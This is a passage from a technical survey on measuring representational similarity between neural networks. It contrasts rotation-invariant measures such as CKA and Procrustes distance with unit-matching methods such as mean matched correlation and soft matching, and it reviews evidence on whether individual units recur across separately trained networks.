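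The mean matched correlation is a score of this kind. It pairs each unit in one network with a different unit in the other, chooses the pairing with the highest total correlation, and averages over the pairs. For two layers with *p* units each,

m(X, Y) = the maximum over all pairings π of (1/*p*) Σᵢ corr(xᵢ, y_π(i)).

Reordering the units of Y changes the best pairing but not its score. The score is 1 only if every unit has a perfectly correlated partner, and calculating it also produces the list of partners. When the layers have equal numbers of units, the score is the same as Khosla and Williams's soft matching correlation score. The next section explains how to find the best pairing without trying them all.

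Ignoring rotation loses much more information. Suppose the units of Y match those of X well, and Q is a rotation that mixes the units of Y so thoroughly that no good matches remain. A rotation-invariant measure gives s(X, Y) = s(X, YQ), so no threshold on the score can separate the case with good matches from the case with none. Collecting more inputs doesn't help, and even a perfect score is consistent with both cases.

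A rotation-invariant measure can rule out a good one-to-one matching when the score is poor, but it can't establish one. If every centred column is scaled to length 1, the dot product of two units is their correlation. The mean matched correlation is the highest average dot product that any permutation can achieve, and the Procrustes cosine *s* is the highest that any rotation can achieve. Permutations are rotations, so the mean matched correlation can't exceed *s*. If *s* is 0.5, the matched units have an average correlation of at most 0.5.

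### Putting a rotated copy into each formula

The earlier sections gave reasons why each measure is invariant to rotation. Substituting XQ for X, where Q is any rotation, gives the whole proof in a few lines:

- CCA depends on X only through its subspace, which the projection matrix X(XᵀX)⁻¹Xᵀ describes. Substituting XQ gives XQ(QᵀXᵀXQ)⁻¹QᵀXᵀ = XQQᵀ(XᵀX)⁻¹QQᵀXᵀ, and since QQᵀ is the identity, this is the same matrix.
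- For SVCCA, XQ = US(QᵀV)ᵀ, so U and S stay the same, and with them the kept directions and their correlations.
- For CKA, the Gram matrix stays the same, as shown earlier, and so do the distances between inputs, which covers the RBF version.
- Procrustes distance is the minimum of ‖XQ − YR‖ over all rotations R. Multiplying by Qᵀ doesn't change the norm, so this equals the minimum of ‖X − YRQᵀ‖. As R runs through all rotations, so does RQᵀ, and the minimum is the same as before.

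All four scores can be computed from the two Gram matrices alone, which contain the dot products between the inputs' activation vectors but no record of what each unit did. The mean matched correlation needs the columns themselves, which Q mixes together, so Q does not cancel.

The running example shows the difference. The last two rows of the table extend the example to imperfect scores. They use the matrix that shares only the unit x1 with the original, and a copy of that matrix rotated by 45 degrees.

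| Compared with the original | Mean CCA | SVCCA | CKA | Procrustes distance | Mean matched correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rotated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.71 |
| Stretched | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.46 | 1 |
| Columns x1 and x3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Columns (x1 + x3)/√2 and (x3 − x1)/√2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.35 |

Of the three altered copies, only the rotated one has units that differ from the original's, and only the mean matched correlation singles it out. CKA and Procrustes distance instead single out the stretched copy, whose units match the original's perfectly. In the last two rows, one matrix shares a unit with the original and the other shares none, but their rotation-invariant scores are identical.

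The value of 0.71 is the cosine of 45 degrees. If we rotate the original by an angle θ, its units become cos θ · x1 + sin θ · x2 and cos θ · x2 − sin θ · x1. Each has a correlation of cos θ with the unit it came from, so the mean matched correlation falls from 1 at 0 degrees to 0.97 at 15, 0.87 at 30 and 0.71 at 45. Beyond 45 degrees, the result depends on how we treat negative correlations. If we keep their signs, the mean continues to fall and reaches 0 at 90 degrees, where one unit has a correlation of 1 with its match and the other has a correlation of −1. If we count a strong negative correlation as a match, the mean rises after 45 degrees and returns to 1 at 90. The rotation-invariant scores stay perfect at every angle.

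A rotation can weaken the matches between units far more in wider layers. If the original units are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the correlation between an original unit and a rotated one is an entry of Q. Each row of Q has length 1, so its entries have a typical size of 1/√*p*, which is 0.125 for 64 units and 0.04 for 512. The best pairing uses some of the larger entries, but after a random rotation of a wide layer, most units still have no close counterpart.

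### What happened to AlexNet's edge detectors

Khosla and Williams's rotation of AlexNet's first-layer filters, described in the last section, is the same experiment on a real network. Before the nonlinearity, a filter's response is the dot product of its weights with a patch of 11 by 11 pixels in three colours, so rotating the filters rotates the representation matrix. CCA, CKA and Procrustes distance therefore treat the original and rotated responses as equivalent, even though the edge detectors have almost disappeared. The soft matching distance, which allows only a matching of units, distinguishes them.

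The demonstration shows that a perfect CKA score between two trained networks can't rule out a rotation between them. It doesn't show that different seeds produce such rotations, because the rotated network wasn't trained. Khosla and Williams distinguish two hypotheses about separately trained networks: they arrive at similar units (the convergent basis hypothesis), or they arrive at similar subspaces with randomly rotated axes (the arbitrary basis hypothesis). A rotation-invariant measure gives the same result under both, however much data there is. Deciding between them requires measuring how far individual units recur across networks, which a later section covers.

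### Which rotations the next layer can undo

Whether it matters that these measures ignore rotations depends partly on whether rotations affect what a network can compute. They don't in a network without nonlinearities, such as f(x) = W₂W₁x. If we rotate the hidden layer by replacing W₁ with QW₁, where Q is a rotation matrix, we can keep the output the same by replacing W₂ with W₂Qᵀ. Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023), in *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, use this case to show that a single hidden unit in a linear network could respond to anything without changing the output.

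The argument fails if a ReLU follows the hidden layer. Suppose the four small matrices contain activations just before a ReLU, which replaces negative entries with zero. In the original network, the activations for the four inputs become (0.5, 0.5), (0.5, 0), (0, 0.5) and (0, 0), which are still distinct. In the rotated copy, they become (0.71, 0), (0, 0), (0, 0.71) and (0, 0). Inputs 2 and 4 now have identical activations there, so no later layer can separate them, whatever its weights. The ReLU lowers the networks' CKA from 1 to 0.63, and their mean CCA after it is 0.85. The measures are invariant to rotations of the recorded matrix, but activations that differ only by a rotation before a nonlinearity generally differ by more than a rotation after it.

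Godfrey and colleagues found that a ReLU layer allows only permutations and positive rescalings of its units. To see why, let z be the column vector entering the ReLU, and suppose that invertible matrices A and B satisfy ReLU(Az) = B ReLU(z) for every z. Applying A before the ReLU then has the same effect as applying B after it.

1. Let z have a 1 in position *j* and zeros elsewhere. The equation then says that column *j* of B is the ReLU of column *j* of A.
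2. Let z have −1 in position *j* instead. The right-hand side is zero, so column *j* of A can't contain a negative number. This holds for every column, so B = A.
3. Suppose that some row of A has two positive entries, *a* in column *j* and *b* in column *k*. Let z have 1 in position *j* and a small negative number −*t* in position *k*. In that row, the left-hand side is *a* − *tb* and the right-hand side is *a*, which is a contradiction.

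Each row of A therefore has exactly one nonzero entry, which is positive. Since A is invertible, each column also has exactly one nonzero entry, so A reorders the units and rescales them by positive factors. Among rotations, only permutations meet this condition. According to *Relative Representations* (2024), the allowed maps for GELU, a smooth alternative to ReLU, are also permutations combined with rescalings.

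The mean matched correlation is invariant to these transformations because it doesn't depend on the order of the units or their scale. The rotation-invariant measures fit the symmetries of a ReLU layer less well, since they are all invariant to rotations that are not symmetries of the layer.

The calculation requires the equation to hold for every possible z, but a real layer may receive only a limited range. *Stimulus symmetries can confound representational similarity analyses* (Pashakhanloo and Zavatone-Veth, 2026) gives an example in which a rotation loses no information. Four ReLU units respond to a point on a circle, with preferred directions 90 degrees apart. Turning all four preferred directions by the same angle rotates the responses before the ReLU. A linear readout can still recover the point exactly, because the units come in opposite pairs and each unit responds to the inputs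 for which the ReLU sets its opposite to zero. However, the geometry after the ReLU changes. At a turn of 45 degrees, the dot product between the responses to two points a quarter-circle apart rises from 0 to 0.5. A rotation-invariant measure would therefore report a difference between two codes that work equally well for any task that treats all directions alike.

### Rotating a trained network and retraining the rest

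Brown and colleagues tested whether ordinary training can recover from a rotation. They trained a small convolutional network to 92% accuracy on CIFAR-10, then applied a random rotation to the first layer's activations before the nonlinearity. They froze that layer and retrained all the later layers on the same data. Next they rotated and froze the second layer, retrained the layers after it, and continued through the network.

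The retrained layers couldn't undo the rotations. Accuracy fell significantly, and the error grew as the procedure reached later layers. For comparison, Brown and colleagues froze the same layers at random weights, and the errors were similar. When they rotated and froze only one layer at a time, the error still rose significantly, and more so for deeper layers. In this single-layer version, CKA computed before the nonlinearity would give the rotated layer and its original a perfect similarity score, even though the later layers perform worse after the rotation.

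Rotating the early layers did less damage than rotating the late ones. This difference may be weak evidence about rotation itself, because other work that Brown and colleagues cite found that a vision network loses little accuracy when random features replace its first layers. In a similar experiment by Godfrey and colleagues, permuting and rescaling the units reduced accuracy less than rotating them did, so the damage comes from mixing the units and not just from disturbing a trained layer.

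A randomly chosen set of axes evidently works badly for a layer whose weights have adapted to a nonlinearity, but many different sets might work well. Brown and colleagues conclude that no single set is necessary, because the networks they trained from different seeds did not learn the same units.

### Why some axes are special

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume et al., 2022) calls a layer's native basis privileged when the architecture makes its axes different from other directions, for example by applying a nonlinearity to each unit separately. Its examples are the units of convolutional networks and of the MLP layers in Transformers (the blocks that process each word's activations separately). It contrasts these with word embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent words at a network's input. Multiplying all the embeddings by an invertible matrix and the following weights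 by its inverse gives a model that behaves identically. The individual embedding units now mean something completely different, so it makes little sense to ask what a single one represents.

A privileged basis makes features more likely to line up with units, but doesn't guarantee that they will. Godfrey and colleagues looked for such alignment by gradually rotating the activations of three ImageNet classifiers and using network dissection to count interpretable units, meaning those that respond to a recognisable concept from a fixed list. In a standard ResNet-50, the number fell as the rotation grew, as earlier work had found for AlexNet. In a ResNet-50 trained without the ReLU at the point of measurement, it didn't fall, and in ConvNeXt, which also has no nonlinearity there, it rose. These two networks also had far fewer interpretable units before rotation. The study tested only one model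 of each kind, so the result is suggestive, but it is what one would expect if the nonlinearity makes the axes special.

*The Spotlight Resonance Method* (Bird, 2025) provides more direct evidence of cause and effect. Bird trained small autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their inputs, with activation functions that act along chosen directions instead of the units' own axes. One had 24 units and 48 such directions. After training, the activations clustered around the chosen directions or their opposites, not around the units' axes. The measured layer had no activation function before it, so the clustering must have come from the learned weights. Although the networks were small and the task simple, changing the directions of the activation function changed where the activations clustered.

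Rotation invariance is easier to justify in the residual stream of a Transformer, the running total to which each layer adds its output. Elhage and colleagues list it as an example without a privileged basis. But one can't rotate it freely at every depth. *Why Geometric Continuity Emerges in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) argues that once the layers contain nonlinearities, the only possible change of basis is a single one shared by the entire network, which the embedding and the final output layer absorb. Brown and colleagues also cite a study that found a few axis-aligned outlier features in the residual stream of large language models.

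Two networks can each have a privileged basis without converging on the same one. For example, two ReLU networks could each depend heavily on their own axes and still use them for different features.

### If features are directions

Researchers who prefer rotation-invariant measures can reply that units are the wrong thing to match. *Representational Alignment Across Model Layers and Brain Regions with Multi-Level Optimal Transport* (2025) presents the geometric argument that two networks can place the inputs at the same distances and angles while using different axes, in which case matching units would exaggerate the difference between them.

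The theory of superposition strengthens this reply. A layer with *p* units has only *p* mutually perpendicular directions, but many more that are nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues propose that networks use these extra directions to represent more features than they have units, although the features then interfere with one another somewhat. The interference matters less when features are rarely active at the same time. One of their toy models has to represent five features with two hidden units. If the features are usually active, it represents the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and leaves out the rest. If each feature is absent 90% of the time, it represents all five, with their directions arranged as a pentagon.

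When a layer with two units represents five features as directions in a pentagon, the directions can't all lie along the two axes, so at least some units must respond to several features. If two seeds produce the same pentagon at different angles, their units may match poorly even though every feature in one network has an exact counterpart in the other. CKA and Procrustes distance correctly give these networks a perfect score, whereas matching units would show a difference that doesn't affect what the networks represent.

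The toy example is a favourable case because its hidden layer has no nonlinearity (the ReLU comes at the output), so its axes aren't privileged, and because the match is exact. When the match is only partial, a rotation-invariant score doesn't identify which features the networks share, just as it doesn't identify which units they share. The score weights directions by their variance or counts them equally, and neither method shows whether a particular feature appears in both networks.

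More recent work also suggests that individual units matter more than the superposition argument might imply, at least where a nonlinearity acts on them. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the smallest set of components that accounts for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. They compared the hidden units of the MLP layers, taken just after the elementwise nonlinearity, with the layers' outputs, where a further set of weights has mixed those units together. The sets of hidden units were about 100 times smaller. With a better method of estimating each unit's effect, about 200 hidden units reproduced the model's behaviour almost perfectly. That is about as few components as are needed when using the features of sparse autoencoders, which researchers developed partly because they expected individual units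 to be hard to use.

Arora and colleagues hypothesize that the advantage comes from the privileged basis. The main tests cover four sentence templates, and a small set of units can control a behaviour even if each unit also does other things. Still, a random rotation of the hidden units would probably spread the same computation over many more of them, and a rotation-invariant measure would give the same result. For these layers, the choice of axes appears to carry information useful to someone studying the model.

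Under some conditions, the geometry of the inputs does determine the units. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) considers populations of units that are optimal for a task under certain cost functions. It proves that if the units' responses differ enough from one another, no rotation preserves optimality, so the units are unique. A researcher who knew that both networks were optimal in this sense could infer matching units from matching geometry, but the score alone does not show whether the networks are optimal.

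Yamins and Nayebi prove a result that needs no such assumption about costs but requires comparing two adjacent layers. Suppose that a linear map, plus a constant, converts one network's activations exactly into the other's, both just before a ReLU and just before the next one. Where a unit's ReLU switches on, the next layer's activations have a crease, which is a change in slope. An invertible linear map can't remove or add creases, so the two networks' creases must line up. Each crease belongs to a single unit, so the units must match, up to rescaling. The rotated copy in the small example fails this test because it agrees perfectly with the original before the ReLU but not after it.

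The theorem covers only units whose nonlinearity the task uses, meaning that the inputs switch the unit on and off and the next layer responds to it. If a layer has 64 units and no network of that design can solve the task without using at least 48 of them, at least 48 of the 64 (75%) must match. Yamins and Nayebi also derive weaker guarantees for networks that agree only approximately, as trained networks do. A high average score at two layers still falls short of the near-exact agreement that would guarantee many matches. For most pairs of seeds, trying to pair the units is the more direct way to find out whether they correspond.

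## How units are matched one to one

To match units, a researcher first correlates every unit in one network with every unit in the other. These correlations form a table with one row per unit of the first network and one column per unit of the second. The entry c_ij is the correlation between unit *i* and unit *j* over the same inputs. If we centre the columns of X and Y and scale each to length 1, the table is the product XᵀY.

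CKA and Procrustes distance also start from XᵀY, though without scaling each column separately, and summarise it in ways that don't change under rotation. Matching instead averages particular entries, one for each matched pair of units.

The first layer of the ImageNet classifiers that Li and colleagues compared has 96 channels, so its table has 9,216 entries. Each entry is computed from about 151 million pairs of activations, one for each position in each of 50,000 images. Correlation can miss relationships that aren't linear, so they repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation narrows down the other's. Seven of the eight best-matched pairs in the first layer stayed the same.

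### Giving each unit its best partner

The simplest method takes the largest entry in each row of the table. If the first network has *p* units, the score is

s(X → Y) = (1/*p*) Σᵢ maxⱼ c_ij.

This is many-to-one matching, because several units in the first network can share a partner while some units in the second have none. Li and colleagues call it "semi-matching", a term from graph theory. Swapping the two networks can change the score.

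For example, suppose the first network has units A and B, the second has units C and D, and all four response vectors lie in one plane. If D points along 0 degrees, A along 30, C along 50 and B along 80, the correlations are the cosines of the angles between them:

| | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| B | 0.87 | 0.17 |

Many-to-one matching pairs both A and B with C, for a score of 0.90, and D plays no part.

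### The assignment problem

Strict one-to-one matching uses each row and each column exactly once, and its score is the mean matched correlation from the previous section. In the example, the best matching pairs A with D and B with C, which gives a mean of 0.87. Starting with the highest correlation would pair A with C, but that leaves B with D and gives a mean of 0.56.

Finding the best set of pairs is known as the assignment problem, which also arises when assigning workers to jobs. Trying every pairing is hopeless for wide layers, but there is a shortcut, which is to let units split themselves between partners. Let P_ij be the share of unit *i* that goes to unit *j*. The problem is then to maximize

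(1/*p*) Σᵢⱼ P_ij c_ij,

where no share is negative and every row and every column of P adds up to 1.

In the example, let *t* be the share of A that goes to C. The constraints then fix all the other shares, and the score is 0.56*t* + 0.87(1 − *t*). This is a straight line in *t*, so its maximum is at one end, *t* = 0, where neither unit is split. With more units, the allowed tables P form a solid with flat faces, and its corners are exactly the permutation matrices, by the Birkhoff–von Neumann theorem. A linear score reaches its maximum at a corner, so splitting units can't improve on the best permutation.

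This turns the search into a linear program, a standard problem with efficient solvers. Khosla and Williams give a running time on the order of *p*³ log *p* for *p* units. For 512 units, *p*³ is about 134 million, a tiny fraction of the number of possible pairings.

Specialised algorithms can also match units. Li and colleagues cite the Hopcroft–Karp algorithm, which in its original form finds the largest number of pairs and ignores how good each pair is. The Hungarian algorithm handles pairs weighted by similarity. *Functional Similarity Metric for Neural Networks* (Kutomanov, 2026) uses it with a different measure of similarity, based on the overlap between the sets of inputs that activate two ReLU units.

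The one-to-one score can never exceed the many-to-one score from the same table, because one-to-one matching can use each unit only once. Li and colleagues found that the two methods gave the same partner for most units, but where they differed, the one-to-one partner was often a much worse match. They suggest that two networks may use different numbers of units for the same job. If one network uses six units to represent faces and the other uses five, the sixth has to be paired with an almost unrelated unit.

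### Soft matching as moving material between warehouses

Layers with different numbers of units cannot be completely matched one to one. Khosla and Williams solved this by treating matching as a transport problem, in which a unit can be split among several matches when the best plan requires it.

Picture each unit as a warehouse, located at its response vector in a space with one axis per input. The first network's *p* warehouses hold one tonne of material between them, 1/*p* each. The second network's *q* warehouses need 1/*q* each. Moving a tonne from warehouse *i* to warehouse *j* costs the squared distance between them, ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖². If P_ij is now the amount moved from *i* to *j*, the soft matching distance is

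d(X, Y) = √(the minimum over P of Σᵢⱼ P_ij ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖²),

where no amount is negative, each row of P adds up to 1/*p* and each column adds up to 1/*q*. When the layers have equal widths, the cheapest plan sends each warehouse's whole stock to a single destination, which is one-to-one matching again. When the widths differ, some warehouses have to split their stock or receive it from several places.

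The soft matching correlation score uses the same constraints but maximizes the average correlation:

s(X, Y) = the maximum over P of Σᵢⱼ P_ij c_ij.

If every column has length 1, the plan that minimizes the distance d also maximizes the correlation score s. The cost ‖xᵢ − yⱼ‖² is then 2 − 2c_ij, where c_ij is the correlation between xᵢ and yⱼ, and the plan's weights sum to 1, so d² = 2 − 2s. If the columns have different lengths, the distance depends on dot products instead of correlations, and units with large activations have more influence on the plan.

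The soft matching distance is a special case of the Wasserstein distance from optimal transport, so it is a metric and, unlike the many-to-one score, is the same in both directions.

Two layers can have a perfect soft matching score without a one-to-one correspondence between their units. If one layer has the units x1 and x2 and another has two copies of each, each unit in the first layer can split its weight between its two copies, and the score is 1. If the second layer has three copies of x1 and one of x2, the score falls to 0.75, because a quarter of the total weight has to move from x2 to a copy of x1. Soft matching therefore compares the share of each layer's units that respond in each way, as well as which responses occur.

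### Networks with three, three and six units

Khosla and Williams use an example to show why the constraint on the second network matters. Networks X and Y have three units each, and no unit in X is correlated with any unit in Y. Network Z has six units, copies of the three in X and the three in Y.

| Networks | Many-to-one, first to second | Many-to-one, second to first | Soft matching |
|---|---|---|---|
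| X and Y | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| X and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Y and Z | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Many-to-one matching can make a wide layer look identical to smaller layers that have nothing in common with each other. Suppose layer Z contains an exact copy of every unit in two unrelated layers, X and Y. Matching either X or Y to Z then gives a perfect score. Strict one-to-one matching has the same problem if it leaves the wider layer's surplus units unpaired. Mean CCA does too, because it averages over the smaller subspace, and Z's subspace contains those of both X and Y.

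Soft matching gives each unit in X a weight of 1/3 and each unit in Z a weight of 1/6. It therefore matches half of each X unit's weight to that unit's copy in Z, at a correlation of 1, and the other half to units copied from Y, at a correlation of 0. The score is 3 × (1/6) × 1 + 3 × (1/6) × 0 = 0.5. The corresponding distances are 1 from X to Z, 1 from Z to Y and √2 from X to Y, which satisfy the triangle inequality.

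(In the original example, Khosla and Williams scale the response curves to length 1 but don't centre them. Six uncorrelated, centred units would give the same scores, but would need at least seven inputs.)

### Units that have no counterpart

Soft matching has to match the full weight of every unit, so noisy or unusual units lower the score. *Partial Soft-Matching Distance for Neural Representational Comparison with Partial Unit Correspondence* (Kapoor, Williams and Khosla, 2026) lets some of the weight go unmatched. Each unit can have up to its full weight matched, and the researcher chooses what fraction of the total weight to match. A unit with almost none of its weight matched has no good match.

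A test on artificial data compared ordinary and partial soft matching, using a reference network of 100 units. Model A contained all 100 units plus 60 units of noise. Model B had 100 units, of which 80 matched the reference. Ordinary soft matching scored A at 0.339 and B at 0.415, so it ranked B higher even though B shared fewer units with the reference. Partial matching reversed the order, scoring A at 0.715 and B at 0.645.

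The result of partial matching depends on the fraction moved. Kapoor and colleagues plot the transport cost against the fraction left behind and choose the point where the curve bends most sharply. In brain recordings, leaving out more measurements raised the score for the rest, so a partial score means little unless the researcher also reports the fraction left out. Partial matching also no longer satisfies the triangle inequality.

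### Signs, held-out inputs and lucky matches

The formulas above keep the signs of correlations, so a strong negative correlation counts as a bad match. This suits ReLU layers, where reversing a unit's sign before the nonlinearity makes it respond to different inputs. In a layer where signs are arbitrary, the absolute values of the correlations make more sense. Khosla and Williams's score can be negative when correlations are signed, although they describe it as lying between 0 and 1. For example, if one network's only unit is x1 and the other's is −x1, the score is −1.

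Choosing the best partner from many also biases the score upwards. With 1,000 independent inputs, the correlation between two unrelated units typically differs from zero by about 0.03. But if a unit has 512 unrelated candidates, the highest correlation among them averages about 0.10 by chance. One-to-one matching has this bias too, since it searches for the best pairing.

The usual remedy is to choose the pairs on one set of inputs and compute their correlations on another. The correlations of chance matches between unrelated units then average out to zero. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (Wu, Saha and colleagues, 2026) uses five-fold cross-validation, in which each fifth of the inputs serves once as the test set. The paper compares 35 vision models from several families and reports the gap between average similarity within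 families and between families, in standard deviations. The gap was 3.59 for soft matching, 3.91 for linear CKA and 3.95 for RSA, so soft matching separated the families almost as well as the other two.

When layers have different widths, Wu and colleagues correlate each unit with the weighted mixture of its partners, whereas Khosla and Williams average its correlations with each partner. The unit (x1 + x2)/√2, matched half to x1 and half to x2, scores 1 by the first method and 0.71 by the second.

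Scoring the matching on held-out inputs removes the effect of chance correlations in the inputs used to find it, but the score can still be positive for other reasons. For example, if most units in both networks respond more strongly to bright images, almost any pairing will have positive correlations on new images too. Showing that individual units recur in both networks requires a further comparison, such as rotating one network's activations and checking whether the score falls.

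### When units mix several features

As the pentagon example in the previous section showed, superposition can leave two networks with the same features but few matching units. Longon, Klindt and Khosla (2025), in *Superposition disentanglement of neural representations reveals hidden alignment*, work out how much this can lower the score. Suppose that the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, and that each unit is a weighted sum of them. Let Z be the table of feature values, scaled so that ZᵀZ is the identity, and let *a* and *b* be the weights of two units, scaled to length 1. The correlation between the units is

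(Z*a*)ᵀ(Z*b*) = *a*ᵀZᵀZ*b* = *a*ᵀ*b*.

The match therefore depends only on how similarly the two units mix the features. If one unit responds to a single feature and the other mixes that feature equally with two more, their correlation is 1/√3, or about 0.58. For an equal mixture of *n* features, it is 1/√*n*. If one network has units that combine features 1 and 2 and features 3 and 4, while the other has units that combine features 2 and 3 and features 4 and 5, all with equal weights, the best pairs have a correlation of only 0.5.

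A low score therefore doesn't show that the features differ. Researchers can recover the features and match those instead of the units, but only if each input activates few features and the mixing roughly preserves the distances between these sparse combinations. An exact recovery method then finds the same features in both networks, apart from their order and signs. Longon and colleagues conclude that the matching score returns to 1, though with their signed formula the recovered features must also have the same signs.

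### Matching sparse autoencoder features instead

To test this, Longon and colleagues trained pairs of toy networks with different seeds to compress 64 features into 8, 16 or 32 units and then reconstruct them. Each feature was active 10% of the time, and the training objective weighted some features more heavily than others. These networks apply a ReLU to the hidden units, unlike the pentagon example, so their axes are privileged. Even so, the two networks in each pair mixed their shared features differently. For almost every unit, the weights on those features had a correlation below 0.5 with the weights of its best match in the other network.

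The researchers then trained a separate sparse autoencoder with 64 features on each network, and calculated soft matching scores on the fifth of the data not used to train the autoencoders. Replacing units with autoencoder features raised the score considerably for the networks with 16 and 32 units. With 32 units, where both seeds represented nearly all 64 features, the score approached 1. With 8 units the score fell, perhaps because the two seeds had few features in common.

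They repeated the experiment with pairs of ImageNet classifiers trained from different seeds, using a ResNet-50 (a convolutional network) and a ViT-B/16 (a Transformer for images). They used 50,000 validation images to compare one intermediate and one deep layer of each:

| Network | Intermediate layer | Deep layer |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Score fell | Score rose |
| ViT-B/16 | Score rose | Score rose more |

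Longon and colleagues suggest that deeper layers represent rarer and more complex features, which are easier to store in superposition. In the ResNet's intermediate layer, the errors the autoencoder introduces may outweigh the benefit of separating the features.

These results fit the theory, but nobody knows the true features of a real classifier, so the autoencoders might be creating the similarities rather than revealing ones already in the networks. Autoencoder features also often change with the autoencoder's seed, so a poor match between two sets of them could come from the autoencoders rather than the networks.

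Linear regression, which predicts each unit from all of the other network's units, gave more mixed results. Scores generally rose when autoencoder features replaced only the predicting network's units, but when features replaced both networks' units, scores fell in every case except the toy networks with 32 units. Autoencoder features also improved predictions of one person's brain responses to images, by 13.9% for the ResNet and 3.5% for the ViT, and results for three other people were similar. But regression can combine many features for each prediction, so these gains don't show that individual units or features match.

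Superposition is a problem for CKA as well as for matching, because it can lower the score of two networks that represent the same features. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance and a large number of inputs, linear CKA depends only on the lengths of each network's feature directions and the angles between them. In the pentagon example, CKA gave a perfect score because one network's arrangement of features was a rotation of the other's. If two networks instead arrange the same features in independent random directions, and have far fewer units than features, CKA is roughly the number of units divided by the number of features. With 100 units and 1,000 features, it is about 0.09.

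Independent random directions are an extreme case, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that similar networks may arrange their features in related ways. But similarity also fell as compression increased when they trained the arrangements from different seeds instead of drawing them at random. In their simulations, a pair of networks sharing only some features could have a higher CKA than a more compressed pair sharing all of them. Switching from matching units to CKA therefore solves the problem of superposition only when the angles between features are similar in both networks.

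## How far individual units recur across seeds

Since 2015, researchers have matched units across separately trained networks, first in image classifiers and later in language models. They regularly find some units with close counterparts in another network and many without. Researchers disagree about what this implies, largely because a matched correlation of, say, 0.3 is hard to interpret without knowing what score to expect from networks whose axes are unrelated.

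### Close matches in the early layers of AlexNet

In the ImageNet classifiers that Li and colleagues compared, which follow the AlexNet design, the correlation between a first-layer unit and its best partner ranged from nearly 1 down to about 0.3. Good matches became much rarer in deeper layers:

| Convolutional layer | Units | Share with no match above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% |
| 2 | 256 | 37% |
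| 3 | 384 | 63% |
| 4 | 384 | 92% |
| 5 | 256 | 75% |

About 80 of the 96 units in the first layer had a correlation above 0.5 with a unit in a network trained from another seed, but only about 30 of the 384 in the fourth layer did. This threshold is low, since at a correlation of 0.5 one unit accounts for a quarter of the other's variance.

A unit with no single partner may still correspond to a combination of a few units. To test this, Li and colleagues predicted each unit from a weighted sum of the other network's units, with a penalty that pushes most of the weights to zero. In the second layer, an average of 2.5 units predicted each unit nearly as well as all 256 did (an error of 0.39 against 0.37). In the first layer, an average of 4.7 units gave an error of 0.24, against 0.17 for all 96. In the three deeper layers, the predictions were poor even without a penalty, with errors between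 0.43 and 0.48, compared with about 0.5 in every layer under the harshest penalty. Li and colleagues couldn't tell whether these layers really differ between networks or whether the prediction model had trained badly.

They concluded that the first two layers represent some features in single units that recur, and spread others over small groups of units that recur only as groups. Mixing units within such a group is a far more limited change than the arbitrary rotations that leave CKA unchanged.

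### Matching groups of units

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018), in *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, defined when a set of units from one network matches a set from another. The two sets match if the response vector of every unit in each set lies close to the subspace spanned by the other set's response vectors. A vector is close if its distance from the subspace is at most a fraction ε of its length.

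To find the largest match, their algorithm starts with all the units in both layers and deletes any unit that fails the test. Each deletion can shrink a subspace and make other units fail, so the algorithm repeats the test until every remaining unit passes. These units are the maximum match, which contains every other match. Wang and colleagues call a match "simple" if it can't be assembled from smaller ones.

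With ε set to 0, the small matrices from earlier sections give these results:

| Compared with the original | Share of units in the maximum match | Simple matches |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped | 100% | Two, each with one unit from each network |
| Rotated | 100% | One, with two units from each network |
| Columns x1 and x3 | 50% | One, with one unit from each network |

The maximum match cannot distinguish the swapped copy from the rotated one, but the sizes of the simple matches can.

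Wang and colleagues trained five networks from different seeds in each experiment, using VGG and ResNet (two families of convolutional network) on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. In most convolutional layers the maximum match contained few of the units, and in deep networks it contained almost none. It was often larger in layers near the input or the output, which the researchers attribute to the images and labels the networks share. Even in those layers there were very few small simple matches, so hardly any units corresponded singly or in small groups.

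This result seems much more negative than the AlexNet result, but the tests differ in strictness. For a single pair of centred units, the distance is the sine of the angle between them, so a correlation of 0.5 corresponds to an ε of 0.87. An ε of 0.3 requires a correlation of at least 0.95.

The low scores are also compatible with the high CKA scores that Kornblith and colleagues found across seeds. If half of a unit's variance lies in directions that the other network shares, its distance from the shared subspace is 0.71 of its length, and the algorithm deletes it at any smaller ε. If most units mix shared and unshared directions like this, the maximum match can be nearly empty even though the two layers share their main directions. Wang and colleagues asked whether the networks had learned different representations or whether subspace matching was a poor measure of similarity. For whole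 layers, the CKA results favour the second explanation, but they don't weaken the finding that few individual units recur.

Language models show a similar contrast between layers and units. Yamins and Nayebi report that John Wu, Belinkov and colleagues (2020) found that models with different architectures can have similar representations overall even when their individual units differ. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, compared GPT-2 models trained from different seeds and found only a small share of units recur.

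### Comparing trained networks with untrained ones

Brown and colleagues studied the question through weight averaging. Averaging the weights of two networks works much better after reordering one network's units to match the other's. Earlier studies had found that, after this reordering, mixing the weights of two wide networks trained on CIFAR-10 raised the error by less than 2 percentage points. One possible explanation is that wide networks learn the same units in a different order.

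To test this, Brown and colleagues trained pairs of ResNet-20 classifiers from different initialisations and with different data orders, at widths up to 32 times the standard one. The mean matched correlation, averaged over all layers, stayed nearly constant as width increased and remained well below 1. Averaging the two networks' weights still worked better at greater widths, even when they left the units in their original order. Averaging a trained network with random weights also did less damage in wider networks. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from wide networks' tolerance of noise in their weights, so successful averaging is weak evidence that units correspond.

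At every width except the narrowest, two untrained networks had a higher matched correlation than two trained networks. Brown and colleagues take this as evidence against the view that training leads networks to the same units.

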